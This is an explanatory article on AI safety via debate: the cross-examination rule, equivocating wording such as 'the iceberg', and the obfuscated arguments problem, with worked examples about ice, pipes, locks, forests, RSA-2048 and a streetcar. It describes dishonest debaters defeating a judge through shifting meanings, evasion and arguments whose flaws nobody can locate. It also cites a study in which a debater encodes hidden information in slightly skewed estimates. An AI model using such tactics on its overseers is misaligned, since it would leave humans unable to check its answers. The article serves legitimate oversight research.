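Focusing on one disputed claim stopped dishonest debaters from changing the subject, but it made vague wording more useful to them. By the last round, the judge sees one small claim without most of the argument it came from, and may not notice if a debater uses a word to mean one thing there and another elsewhere. In the physics debates, Barnes and colleagues often found that a seemingly straightforward phrase had several reasonable interpretations, and that the result could depend on which one the judge had in mind.

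The character limits added to the problem, because explaining an unfamiliar concept precisely may take far more than the 250 characters allowed for an argument. The judge couldn't simply rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters had the same limit and would inevitably be ambiguous too.

Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false conclusion, Y. They claim that X is true and that X implies Y. They word X so that it has a weak reading, which is true but doesn't imply Y, and a strong reading, which implies Y but is false. If the honest debater attacks X, the dishonest debater says they meant the weak reading. If the honest debater attacks the step from X to Y, the dishonest debater says they meant the strong one. Neither reading supports the whole argument, but the dishonest debater only has to defend one part of it at a time.

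This trick closely resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a more modest one when challenged. If X has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent meant. The trick becomes a serious problem when specifying the meaning would take more text than the judge can read.

### What does "the iceberg" include?

The problem came up in debates about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that once the air gets out, the iceberg sits lower and "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". Here X is the claim that the iceberg displaces more water than before, and Y that the water spills over.

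For example, suppose the ice cube with 90 grams of ice has its 20 cubic centimetre bubble below the waterline, and water fills the hole when the air escapes. Until the ice melts, the cube displaces 90 cubic centimetres of water, both before and after the air escapes. At first, ice takes up 70 of those and air takes up 20. Once the air has gone, ice takes up all 90, so the cube sits lower in the water.

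| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Volume below the waterline before | Volume below the waterline after | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | 70 | 90 | Yes | Not necessarily, because the ice may only replace air |
| The ice and the air | 90 | 90 | No | Yes |

If the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater says that "the iceberg" means the ice, and more of the ice is now underwater. If the honest debater disputes that the water spills over, the dishonest debater says that "the iceberg" means the whole object, and the water must rise if the whole object displaces more of it.

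The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge by pointing out that the opponent's original argument needed the total displacement to increase, while the opponent is now defending an increase for the ice alone. Barnes and colleagues thought this might work sometimes but found it unreliable in practice. They expected more trouble with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement, which are fairly easy to understand.

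Even in this example, "the iceberg" wasn't the only ambiguous term. The "displacement due to" the iceberg could mean the volume of ice below the waterline (70 cubic centimetres) or the volume of water that the ice displaces by its weight (90). "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the force with which the iceberg presses down, which is slightly smaller because the air holds it up a little. The iceberg also displaces air, which a debater might count. Together, these choices give a six-word phrase more than a dozen possible meanings.

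### Asking an earlier copy

Barnes first looked for a way to make debaters commit to their claims in advance. Irving and colleagues had done this in their image experiment, but committing to a false digit is easier than committing to every claim in an argument, which can branch in a huge number of directions. Barnes told Filan that she had considered making debaters list every claim they might need and use only those. This was hopeless, because an opponent could always look for a question that the list didn't cover.

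Barnes discussed the problem with Christiano. As she remembered it, he mentioned it to Chelsea Voss, who had done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking the question to a version of the debater that didn't have the later knowledge. This became the cross-examination rule. Barnes said it was the part of the debate rules she was most pleased with.

The rule suits AI debaters because developers can copy a model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that developers can get the same effect with a language model by removing earlier messages from the text it reads before it answers.

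Under the February 2020 rules, a debater can cross-examine the opponent instead of making an argument. The debater picks an earlier claim, objection or answer by the opponent and writes a question. A copy of the opponent, taken just after they wrote that text, answers it. The question and answer can each be at most 200 characters. The debater can ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time.

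The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so if it is asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air, it can't tell which answer will help. It can always give the same answer, which commits the debater to one meaning, or it can vary its answers and risk a contradiction. If it chooses each meaning half the time, the chance that ten answers all agree is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%.

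Cross-examination doesn't penalise ordinary vagueness. The team defined the meaning of a statement as whatever the debater would have said it meant immediately after writing it. An honest debater can write "the iceberg" without defining it, as long as their copy would explain the phrase the way they later use it. But being able to ask ten times and pick one answer also helps dishonest debaters. If an honest copy gives a careless answer 2% of the time, an opponent with ten tries has an 18% chance of getting a careless answer to quote.

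### Three possible replies about the iceberg

In Barnes and colleagues' example, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice, and uses the answer to decide what to do next.

If the copy usually says "only the ice", the honest debater quotes this answer and attacks the step to the conclusion. More ice underwater doesn't mean the iceberg displaces more water in total, and the water spills over only if the total increases.

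If the copy usually says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air now counts as part of the iceberg, and it escapes instead of sinking. Using the numbers above, the honest debater could also point out that the total displacement is 90 cubic centimetres both before and after.

The copy might also refuse to answer or say that neither option is right. The honest debater can then rephrase the question to address the complaint. If the copy is still evasive, the debater can quote its replies to show the judge that the opponent is being unhelpful.

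Barnes and colleagues were least sure about this third case. They argued that evasion hurts a debater, who has to say something specific to make an argument at all. Suppose the honest debater asks whether claim C is true, and the copy says the question is badly framed. If the opponent later relies on C, the honest debater can quote that reply against them. But the team thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

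Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) suggested a possible way to catch evasive copies by combining cross-examination with tools for looking inside a model. A debater could then inspect an earlier copy of the opponent as well as question it. Human debaters couldn't be inspected in this way.

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help and looked promising in several practical examples, but their evidence was informal.

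### Arguments too large to write down

A single question can settle what "the iceberg" means, but a large argument may contain far more ambiguity. To see whether cross-examination could still work, the team modeled a large argument as a long computation.

Suppose a computer runs for 2^100 steps, and its memory holds much more than a judge could read. The dishonest debater lies about what the memory contains at the end. To support the lie, they describe the memory at the start, halfway through and at the end.

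If the memory were small, the debater would have to state its exact contents each time. The honest debater could then repeatedly pick the faulty half, as in the prime-counting game, and reach a single step after about a hundred choices.

When a computation uses a large memory, the debater can describe its states only roughly. After a few rounds, the debate might concern a stretch of the computation that begins in state X, passes through Y and ends in Z. A huge number of exact states that fit the description of Y might follow from some version of X, and a huge number of others might lead to some version of Z. There may be no state that does both, but the dishonest debater can use the first group to defend the first half of the stretch and the second group to defend the second half. The description of Y is ambiguous in the same way as "the iceberg" in the physics debate.

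Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the opponent, taken from the start of the debate, what any one bit of the memory was at any one step. Suppose that for each such question, the copy gives one answer more than half of the time. Together, these answers amount to a full record of the computation, although nobody has written it down. The honest debater can treat this record as the opponent's real argument and steer the debate towards a step where it goes wrong.

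One step involves only a few bits, so the judge can check it. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits at the last moment to make the step look correct, the honest debater asks the early copy about that bit several times and will very probably get an answer that contradicts the change.

Cross-examination raised the theoretical limit of debate. Without it, debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out who should win by trying the possible transcripts one at a time, which takes little more memory than storing a single transcript. With cross-examination, the result also depends on how the copies would answer questions that never appear in the transcript. Barnes and colleagues reported that debate could then solve problems in NEXP, for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. NEXP resembles NP, except that the solutions can be exponentially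 long, far too long for a debater to write out. It contains all of PSPACE, and computer scientists generally believe it is larger.

Like the original PSPACE result, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, the honest debater has to find a mistake somewhere in 2^100 steps. Barnes later told Filan that this assumption was totally unreasonable for real models, even if a model had clever shortcuts for some problems that look intractable to people.

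The argument also assumes that the honest debater knows how the opponent's copies will answer, because nobody could ask about every bit of every state. Barnes and colleagues justified this by saying that the two debaters are copies of each other, so each knows what the other knows. A reader objected in the comments that identical models might still know different things. For example, if two copies of a person each had to solve a different puzzle as fast as possible, neither would spend time on the other's puzzle. Another commenter replied that the debaters would share both their learned parameters and their activations, the intermediate results that a neural network computes as it runs, which would make them more like one model with two outputs than two separate thinkers. This would make the assumption more plausible, though the commenter said there was a fair amount of uncertainty about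 such details.

Later theoretical work removed the need for unlimited computing power by considering smaller problems. In the simplest method from Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023), one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. The honest debater can do this in polynomial time, but only if the computation is short enough to write out in full. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated that for a computation with m elementary operations, the judge has to read at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million operations. They also called this method cross-examination, although here the second debater points to an error instead of asking an earlier copy what it meant.

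### Replacing the copy in human debates

Human debaters can't forget what has happened since they wrote something, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes to give people roughly the same incentives.

The first was good-faith backtracking. If a debater's answer to a cross-examination question surprises their opponent, the debate goes back to the round the question was about. The debater confirms their answer, and both sides replay the debate from there. The opponent can then make different moves. In the iceberg debate, an honest debater who had expected "only the ice" but heard "the ice and the air" could go back and attack a different claim.

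If a debate finishes without backtracking, both sides could predict every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as committing to those answers in advance. But a debater who expects to lose could keep forcing the debate back, and in theory the game could take exponentially long. The method therefore depends on both people cooperating with the rules and telling each other beforehand what they mean. Barnes and colleagues thought this was acceptable in experiments because the people were only standing in for AI systems that could use real copies.

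The second substitute used teams of two. Suppose Alice debates Bob while their teammates, Anna and Ben, wait outside. Alice and Bob can write as many notes as they like about what they mean, which both of them can read but the judge can't. If Alice suspects Bob has changed an answer to suit the current stage of the debate, she can challenge it.

Ben then reads the debate and the notes up to the point the question was about, and gives his own answer. Anna reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer is Ben's. If she guesses correctly, her team wins the debate. When Bob has been changing his story, Ben's answer should tend to differ from Bob's in a predictable way, so Anna should do better than chance.

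Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this method when they published it, and readers soon found problems. Anna can guess correctly half the time even if Bob has been completely consistent. If Alice is dishonest and has only a 10% chance of convincing the judge, she can raise her chance of winning to 50% by making a baseless challenge. One reader called this a fatal flaw and argued that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of success.

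A challenge also lets Anna see the whole debate, so Alice might make one just to share information with her teammate. Allowing only one challenge per debate could make things worse, because a dishonest team might use it early to keep the honest team from challenging. Another reader pointed out that Ben might be able to predict how the debate would go and what Bob would say, and then match Bob's answer without having seen the later rounds.

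One reader suggested asking Bob and Ben the same yes-or-no question and letting Alice win if their answers differed. This would remove Anna's lucky guess, but Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree. Bob and Ben could also agree to always say yes. The reader replied that Alice could then ask questions where "yes" would help her argument. Yes-or-no answers are easy to compare, but they reveal less than answers in a debater's own words.

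In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a simpler team version with no guessing. When a debater asks a cross-examination question about a statement, a teammate of the person who wrote it sees the debate only up to that statement and answers in the writer's place. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes, since otherwise their teammate may say something they didn't intend. Barnes and Christiano still listed backtracking as an option, and advised debaters to tell each other as much as possible in advance about how they would answer.

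### Would training settle down?

Barnes and colleagues worried that the rule might cause strange behaviour in AI training. A dishonest debater wants its answers to agree with those of its earlier copies, but doesn't want the honest debater to predict them. This is hard when the honest debater is also a copy.

The researchers compared the problem to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other. Teammates must play the same move or they lose, and they can't agree on a move in secret. If one team settles on rock, the other team can predict this and play paper. If the players choose at random, teammates will match only a third of the time.

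Barnes and colleagues suspected that the cross-examination game has no equilibrium, meaning no combination of strategies that neither side would want to change. Models trained on it might therefore keep changing their strategies without ever settling on honest ones. The human debates couldn't test this, because it concerns how models would behave over many rounds of training.

A debater can also use consistent answers for purposes other than winning the debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a version of debate in which a debater estimates a probability at each step and loses a dispute only if the estimate is wrong by more than a set margin. They found that a debater could make its estimates slightly too high or too low to convey information about an unrelated matter, and still win. The amount of information could grow in proportion to the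 number of rounds. They proposed checking for errors that persist over several rounds, which would limit this strategy but wouldn't stop a debater from conveying information in other ways.

Cross-examination can make a debater commit to one argument, but the opponent still has to find the mistake in it. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater understood floating well enough to find a mistake under either meaning. Someone who understood it less well could get the same answer, "only the ice", and still not know which claim to attack. In an argument with hundreds of steps, even an expert might know only that at least one step was wrong.

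## When did debaters first meet arguments that neither side could refute?

In the second half of 2019, the team at OpenAI ran into an argument that neither side could refute, during a debate about water pipes. In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues called this the "long computation problem" and listed it as the next thing to work on. The name covers any argument that is too long or confusing for either debater to check, whether or not a computer is involved. The better-known name, "obfuscated arguments", followed in December 2020.

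The problem arises because the judge treats an argument as correct if the opposing debater can't show a flaw in it. Debate can't easily do without this rule, since a judge who doesn't know the subject has little else to go on. If saying "there's a mistake in there somewhere" were enough, either debater could defeat any argument. The rule also keeps debates short, because the judge can accept every claim that nobody challenged.

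The rule fails when a debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find where. A very large argument with a small flaw will then stand, even if the honest debater is certain the flaw exists.

Barnes and colleagues described the result as a dishonest win in one place and a forced draw in another. The difference probably depends on the honest debater's own case. If neither side can find a flaw in the other's argument, both of their contradictory answers count as correct under the rule, and the judge has no way to choose between them.

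### The water-pipe debate

In this debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes.

*Physics 101*, a set of university lecture slides, has a similar puzzle about a large bucket with two drains. One drain is a hole in the side at the bottom. The other is a pipe that leaves the bucket near the top and bends down until its opening is level with the hole. Water flows out of both at the same speed because both openings are at the same height.

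Energy explains why the route doesn't matter. When a litre leaves the bucket, the surface drops a little, as if that litre had fallen from the surface to the opening. The fall gives the water the same energy of motion whether it went through the hole or the pipe, if it loses none to friction. If one jet were faster, someone could point it upwards and it would rise above the surface. It could then turn a wheel on its way back down into the bucket, and the wheel would run forever without fuel. Physicists are confident that no such perpetual motion machine can exist.

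Barnes believed the honest answer because, without friction, both pipes had to squirt equally far, or somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. She also concluded that any correct argument that one pipe squirts further would have to involve friction or some other loss of energy, which happens only in real pipes.

The dishonest case used Bernoulli's principle, a standard result about moving fluids. It went roughly like this:

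1. If two stretches of water are at the same height, the pressure is lower where the water flows faster.
2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. So water from the pipe with the higher pressure squirts further.

Bernoulli's principle applies only when no energy is lost. By Barnes's reasoning, an argument that relied on it couldn't correctly show that the pipes differ. The honest debater was therefore "pretty sure" that the argument was wrong, but couldn't identify the faulty step.

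The likeliest culprit is the claim that higher pressure makes water squirt further. The textbook chapter *Fluid Mechanics* gives Bernoulli's equation as

p + ½ρv² + ρgy = constant,

where p is the pressure, ρ the density of the fluid, v its speed, g the strength of gravity and y the height. The equation works like a budget. Water at a fixed height can have more pressure or more speed, but the total stays the same.

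Suppose a wide pipe and a narrow pipe carry water from the same tank and end in identical small nozzles at the same height. At that height, pressure and motion add up to 100 units in each pipe, counting only pressure above that of the surrounding air. The water in the wide pipe moves slowly, so it might have 90 units of pressure and 10 of motion. The water in the narrow pipe moves twice as fast, which gives it 40 units of motion and leaves 60 of pressure. When the water comes out into the open air, the extra pressure disappears and all 100 units become motion. Both jets therefore leave at the same speed, because the higher pressure in the wide pipe only makes up for its slower water.

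A debater with this explanation ready could have attacked the right step. Barnes had the right answer and a good reason for it, but not this explanation. Other people with some training also make mistakes about water in pipes. The educational series Practical Engineering describes a bucket-filling question, from the online notes for a college physics class, that the professor had answered incorrectly.

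This argument was short but confusing. The honest debater could have challenged a step at random, but under the February 2020 rules the whole debate might then have depended on that choice. Even picking the flawed step might not have settled the debate. The third step sounds right to a layperson, because higher pressure often does make water squirt further. For example, water leaves a hole near the bottom of a bucket faster than one near the top, because the pressure is greater there. The dishonest debater could have supported the step with true examples like this one, and the honest debater would then have had to find the mistake in a new and larger argument.

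### Why the simpler argument couldn't settle it

The honest debater did have a short, persuasive argument, which was that perpetual motion is impossible. A sensible judge might have found this argument about energy simpler than the other debater's and picked the right answer.

Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this. Comparing the overall strength of two large arguments is much harder than checking one small claim, and the team expected it to scale less well to subjects the judge doesn't understand.

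Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might notice that an argument looked fishy, because arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments about forces and motion. In a debate about quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Recognizing that one approach is cleaner than another takes experience with the subject, and the judge in a debate is chosen because they lack it.

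A preference for simple arguments could also favour the wrong side. In the ice cube puzzle, "the air takes up room under the water and then escapes, so the level falls" is at least as simple as the correct explanation, which relies on the fact that floating objects displace their own weight. If judges rewarded simplicity, dishonest debaters would learn to offer more arguments like it.

### The missing witness

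Barnes and colleagues described two abstract cases to separate the problem from the details of physics. In the first, the debaters argue over whether at least one string of zeros and ones passes a certain test. Computer scientists call such a string a witness, because anyone can run the test on it and see that the answer is yes.

A lock with a row of switches works the same way. Each switch can be up or down, and the debaters disagree about whether any setting opens the lock. The honest debater says that one does, because the lock opened when it left the factory and nobody has altered it since, but neither debater knows which setting it is.

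The dishonest debater says that no setting opens the lock and divides the claim into two cases:

- No setting with the first switch up opens it.
- No setting with the first switch down opens it.

If exactly one setting works, one of these claims is true and the other is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which is which, so they have to guess. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen claim according to the position of the second switch, and the honest debater guesses again. After the last switch, only one setting remains, and the judge tries it.

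The honest debater wins only if every guess was right. With n switches, the probability is

(1/2)ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ.

For twenty switches, this is about one in a million. In almost every debate, the judge tries a setting, sees that the lock stays shut and concludes that the dishonest debater was right. Having more settings that work improves the honest debater's chances only in proportion to their number. If 1,000 of the million or so settings opened the lock, the honest debater would still lose about 999 debates out of 1,000.

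A computer could try every setting of a twenty-switch lock, and the honest debater would then know which case to challenge. But each extra switch doubles the work. A hundred switches have 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or more than a thousand billion billion billion, far too many to try. The original theorem about debate avoids this difficulty only because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

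Cross-examination doesn't help with the lock either. Unlike the debater who switched between two meanings of "the iceberg", the dishonest debater here has committed to a definite argument with a definite mistake in it, and has no more idea than the honest debater where the mistake is. An earlier copy of this debater, asked whether a particular setting works, will always say that it doesn't, and will nearly always be right.

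### Spreading a false total

In the second case, the debaters know much more but still can't find the mistake. They have to count things in a large range. They can count small ranges exactly and estimate larger ones. Their estimates are right on average but slightly off each time. They also happen to know the exact total for this range.

A hypothetical forest is divided into 1,024 plots. Both debaters know from a survey that it contains exactly 50,000 trees. They can count the trees in a single plot, but have to estimate the number in any larger area. The dishonest debater claims that there are 50,008.

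To defend this total, they need a count for each half of the forest. They estimate each count, compare the sum with the claimed total, and divide the difference equally between the two halves.

| | Western half | Eastern half | Whole forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest debater's estimate | 24,950 | 25,030 | 49,980 |
| Count they claim | 24,964 | 25,044 | 50,008 |
| True count | 24,961 | 25,039 | 50,000 |
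| Trees too many in the claim | 3 | 5 | 8 |

In this example the two estimates add up to 28 less than the false total, so the dishonest debater adds 14 to each. The claimed counts now match that total, and each is within a few trees of the truth. The honest debater knows that the counts can't both be right, but doesn't know the true count for either half. An estimate that is typically off by about ten trees won't reveal an error of three or five.

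The honest debater picks a half at random, and the dishonest debater does the same thing with the two quarters inside it. On average, the number of extra trees halves each time. After three rounds, the disputed area contains 128 plots and about one extra tree. Until then, a random choice does little harm because both halves tend to contain errors. After that, one half usually contains the extra tree and the other is exactly right, so each random choice has an even chance of missing the error. Seven rounds remain, and the probability of choosing the half with the error every time is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128.

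The final result is easier to see by counting plots. If the eight extra trees are in eight different plots, ten random halvings lead to one of those plots with probability

8 / 1,024 ≈ 0.8%.

In more than 99 debates out of 100, the judge looks at a plot whose trees the dishonest debater has counted correctly. Barnes and colleagues make the general point that if a debate has many more rounds than log₂ of the number of errors, the honest debater probably won't find any, because each random choice rules out about half of the remaining errors. This debate has eight errors and ten rounds, and log₂(8) is 3.

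The method depends on reasonably good estimates. A debater with poor estimates would claim too many trees in some areas and too few in others, which would leave more faulty plots. With 100 faulty plots instead of eight, the honest debater would reach one almost 10% of the time. A dishonest debater who knows the subject well is therefore harder to catch, even though they know no better than a less informed one where their own mistakes are.

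The penalty for choosing the next subject further discourages the honest debater from looking for the mistake. At the earlier rates of 0.1 points per choice and 5 for exposing a mistake, the honest debater would lose 1 point by making ten choices in the forest. A 0.8% chance of winning 5 points is worth only 0.04 points on average, so the honest debater would do better to leave the false total unchallenged.

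### What researchers already knew

The original debate paper contained most of the theoretical elements of the problem. Its theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, which Irving and colleagues listed among the things a better theory should change.

Irving and colleagues again assumed that a debater could find the mistake in their example of a proof that runs to thousands of pages. Alice says the proof is wrong and names a lemma on page 1,729 as the first mistake. Because she has committed to that lemma, she can't keep rejecting one statement after another, and the debate soon narrows to a step that the judge can check. They used the example to ask whether a judge could follow such a debate.

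Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledged that no practical system could play perfectly. They hoped that debaters who came close would still try to be honest, though they might miss some arguments, but called this hope "far from a solid argument". They also suggested that a model might need more capacity to play the debate game than to know the answer directly. Barnes was in this position when she knew the answer about the pipes but couldn't defeat the argument against it. In 2018, however, the authors worried that models trained by debate would be weaker than other models, so developers might not use them. They didn't discuss dishonest debaters exploiting the gap between knowing an answer and being able to defend it.

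Irving and colleagues came close to describing the situation in the forest when they suggested in the paper that each debater could see the other's activations. They thought this would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". The honest debater in the forest could see that the opponent knows the true total is 50,000 and is therefore lying. But the honest debater still couldn't see which half's count is too high, because the opponent doesn't know that either.

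The paper also described a wrong argument made entirely of plausible steps. Suppose Alice has to simulate a process that involves chance, such as the weather, and report a typical outcome. She can choose the random events so that each step looks normal but the final result is extremely improbable. It is like reporting that a fair coin came up heads a hundred times in a row. No single toss is suspicious, so a debate that narrows to one toss won't reveal the problem.

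In the coin example, Bob can point out the total number of heads. Irving and colleagues thought a similar overall measure might expose some misleading simulations, but they didn't believe one would always exist, and they left the problem open. This problem differs from the lock and the forest because the run of heads contains no faulty toss, whereas a lucky or tireless opponent could find a faulty plot.

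The 2018 paper recommended rewarding debaters who admitted ignorance on questions that were too hard, if they could justify it. This is reasonable when neither debater can answer the question. It is less useful when the honest debater knows the answer but can't find the flaw in the opponent's argument. If the judge then decides that nobody can know how far the water squirts or how many trees there are, the dishonest debater has still kept a correct answer from winning.

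Barnes and Christiano later credited Irving and others with raising the general problem several years earlier. The problem is that the best way to play some debates requires an impossible amount of computation, so debate may well fail. Barnes told Filan that this problem was already in the original paper. The February 2020 account of the long computation problem also drew on ideas from the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave.

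The earlier warnings mostly concerned formal problems, where someone might hope to recognise an impossible computation and rule it out. The argument about the pipes used an ordinary textbook principle and required no computation. Barnes came up with it while looking for the best case she could make for a wrong answer, as every dishonest debater has a reason to do.

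## What is an obfuscated argument, and why could the judge not recognise one?

On 23 December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and said they had no fix for it.

In February, Barnes and colleagues mostly described the honest debater's difficulty, as in the debate about water pipes. The December write-up added a difficulty for the judge, which is that some true answers also need long arguments that nobody can check completely. A judge who could tell these from obfuscated arguments could reject the obfuscated ones, but Barnes and her co-author couldn't see how to tell them apart.

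### The definition

An obfuscated argument supports a conclusion that both debaters know is wrong, and it meets three conditions:

1. A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
2. The argument is so large that a debater who searches it without knowing where to look is unlikely to find a flaw.
3. Neither debater knows where the flaws are. The best the honest debater can do is say that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

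In an argument with 1,000 steps and one mistake, ten random checks have only a 1% chance of finding the mistake. Random checks would soon find a mistake if half of the steps were wrong, and the debaters could go through every step if there were only twenty. If the honest debater knew which step was wrong, they could steer the debate towards it.

Every step of an obfuscated argument can be clearly worded, but nobody can locate the mistake, including the person who wrote the argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes the related point that finding the flaw is computationally intractable for both debaters, but that anyone who expanded the whole argument would see that it was false.

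Some honest arguments look almost the same as obfuscated ones. Both debaters know that the conclusion is right, but the argument is complex and conjunctive, meaning that many steps must all be correct. Even a few flaws could ruin it, and it is too large for a random search to find any flaws that existed. The dishonest debater says that there are enough flaws to invalidate the argument, but that they can't tell where the flaws are.

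In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument and two people who disagree about how likely it is to contain a mistake. Checking a few steps barely helps, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one. If the judge in the 1,000-step example starts out undecided and finds ten random steps to be correct, they should be only about 50.3% confident that the argument is sound.

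The judge could learn more from the opponent's failure to find a flaw, as long as the opponent would normally have found one that existed. If debaters find an existing flaw 95% of the time, an undecided judge who hears no specific objection should be about 95% confident in the argument. If they find it only 1% of the time, the judge should remain almost as undecided as before.

Barnes and Christiano therefore added that the two kinds of argument are hard to tell apart only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there was one. This may be because the opponent wouldn't have found it, because the honest debater doesn't know whether they would have, or because the honest debater knows from experience with many similar problems but can't prove it to the judge.

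A judge who can't tell an obfuscated argument from a sound one has to treat them the same way. If the judge accepts both, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument. If the judge rejects both, an honest debater loses whenever the only explanation is long and depends on every step, because the opponent can always say there must be a mistake somewhere.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues faced this choice when they designed the debate rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their rules require arguments to be "stable", which roughly means that small errors in judging individual steps don't change the conclusion much. For some problems, every argument a debater could feasibly produce is unstable. The rules then reject the argument even if it is true, because it can't be distinguished from a false argument of the same kind. The researchers described this as erring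 on the side of safety.

Shorter definitions often mention only dishonest arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a claim broken into subclaims, one of which is false, where the opponent can do no better than guess which one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a dishonest argument that one debater can produce efficiently but the other can't refute efficiently. These definitions explain why the honest debater has trouble refuting the argument. But if only dishonest arguments had these features, the judge could reject every argument that had them without rejecting any honest ones.

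### A number nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano first illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge. It is the product of two very large primes, which nobody has published. In the example, the honest debater says the number has prime factors other than itself, and the dishonest debater says it is prime.

The honest debater doesn't need to know the factors, because some tests can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding any. For example, if an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91, the remainder is 64. This proves that 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13.

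The honest debater runs a test of this kind on RSA-2048 and gives a proof that the test works:

1. Lemma L is true.
2. Lemma L implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

In the example of 91, the lemma would be the rule about remainders, which mathematicians call Fermat's little theorem.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
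2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. The dishonest debater chooses X so that the two claims seem about equally likely. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but not which. Someone who could always tell which claim to challenge could keep narrowing the range until only a factor was left, and so factor RSA-2048.

The honest debater can get the first choice right, because one prime factor of RSA-2048 is smaller than its square root and the other is larger. If X is below the square root, there must be a factor above X, and if X is above the square root, there must be a factor below it. The honest debater has to start guessing once the debaters are dividing a range that contains only one factor. The range up to the square root contains about 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers, so the honest debater would have to guess correctly about a thousand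 times in a row to reach the smaller factor.

The dishonest debater can also complain that one of the steps in the honest proof must be wrong, but that they don't know which. As the debaters break their arguments into smaller steps, they keep reaching a claim that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. This claim is always correct in the honest argument, and in the dishonest one it is wrong only if the debaters happen to reach a factor, which is very rare.

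The judge could tell the arguments apart by checking enough steps of the honest proof. But if there were resources for that, the debaters could write out their whole proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check them. A reader of the write-up suggested something similar, in which the debaters would write out detailed arguments at the start and then quote passages from each other's. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write out in full.

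### Why the example was too easy

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular argument would cause trouble in a real debate, because the two sides' arguments look different. A proof that a primality test works is fairly short. Barnes told Filan that it would be "kind of obvious" that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than finding the factors.

The honest debater can use this to persuade the judge, because the opponent should have been able to point out any mistake in the proof. The honest debater's own failure to name a factor proves nothing, because factoring a number this large is known to be extremely hard. Judges could also learn to reject any argument that can be refuted only by solving a famously hard problem.

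This defence isn't perfect even in mathematics, where people have believed incorrect proofs for years. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, and Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later. In the meantime, anyone who took the lack of objections as evidence for the proof would have been misled. The theorem turned out to be true, so a flawed argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

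### The physics trees

A judge might not recognise an obfuscated argument that looked like ordinary physics. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they had been studying. Their three examples were about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

The write-up explains how to read these argument trees but quotes only a fragment of one. It links to the full trees, and readers have reported that some of its links are private or no longer work.

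Each node in a tree is a question with an honest answer, marked H, and a dishonest answer, marked D. The nodes below it are subquestions with their own honest and dishonest answers. Together, the dishonest answers to the subquestions are supposed to show that the dishonest answer above them is best. The argument is flawed if they don't show this, or if any dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one.

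In the quoted fragment, answering "yes" to two subquestions is supposed to imply "It speeds up". This would fit the train problem, which is probably the puzzle "Switch" from *Thinking Physics*. A student on Physics Forums, 15ongm, quoted a puzzle of this kind, in which a streetcar coasts without friction around a large circular track and then switches to a smaller one. The question is whether its speed increases, decreases or stays the same.

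The streetcar keeps the same speed because the track pushes it at right angles to its motion, which changes only its direction. This matches the answer to "Switch" on a physics answer sheet from the University of California, Santa Barbara.

A simple tree for the wrong answer might begin with these two subquestions:

| Subquestion | Dishonest answer | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the streetcar have the same angular momentum on both tracks? | Yes | No |
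| If it does, must it move faster on the smaller track? | Yes | Yes |

The streetcar's angular momentum is its mass times its speed times its distance from the centre of the circle. If this stayed the same, halving the distance would double the speed. The argument sounds convincing because skaters spin faster for the same reason when they pull in their arms. But the streetcar's angular momentum changes, because the track doesn't always push it towards the same centre.

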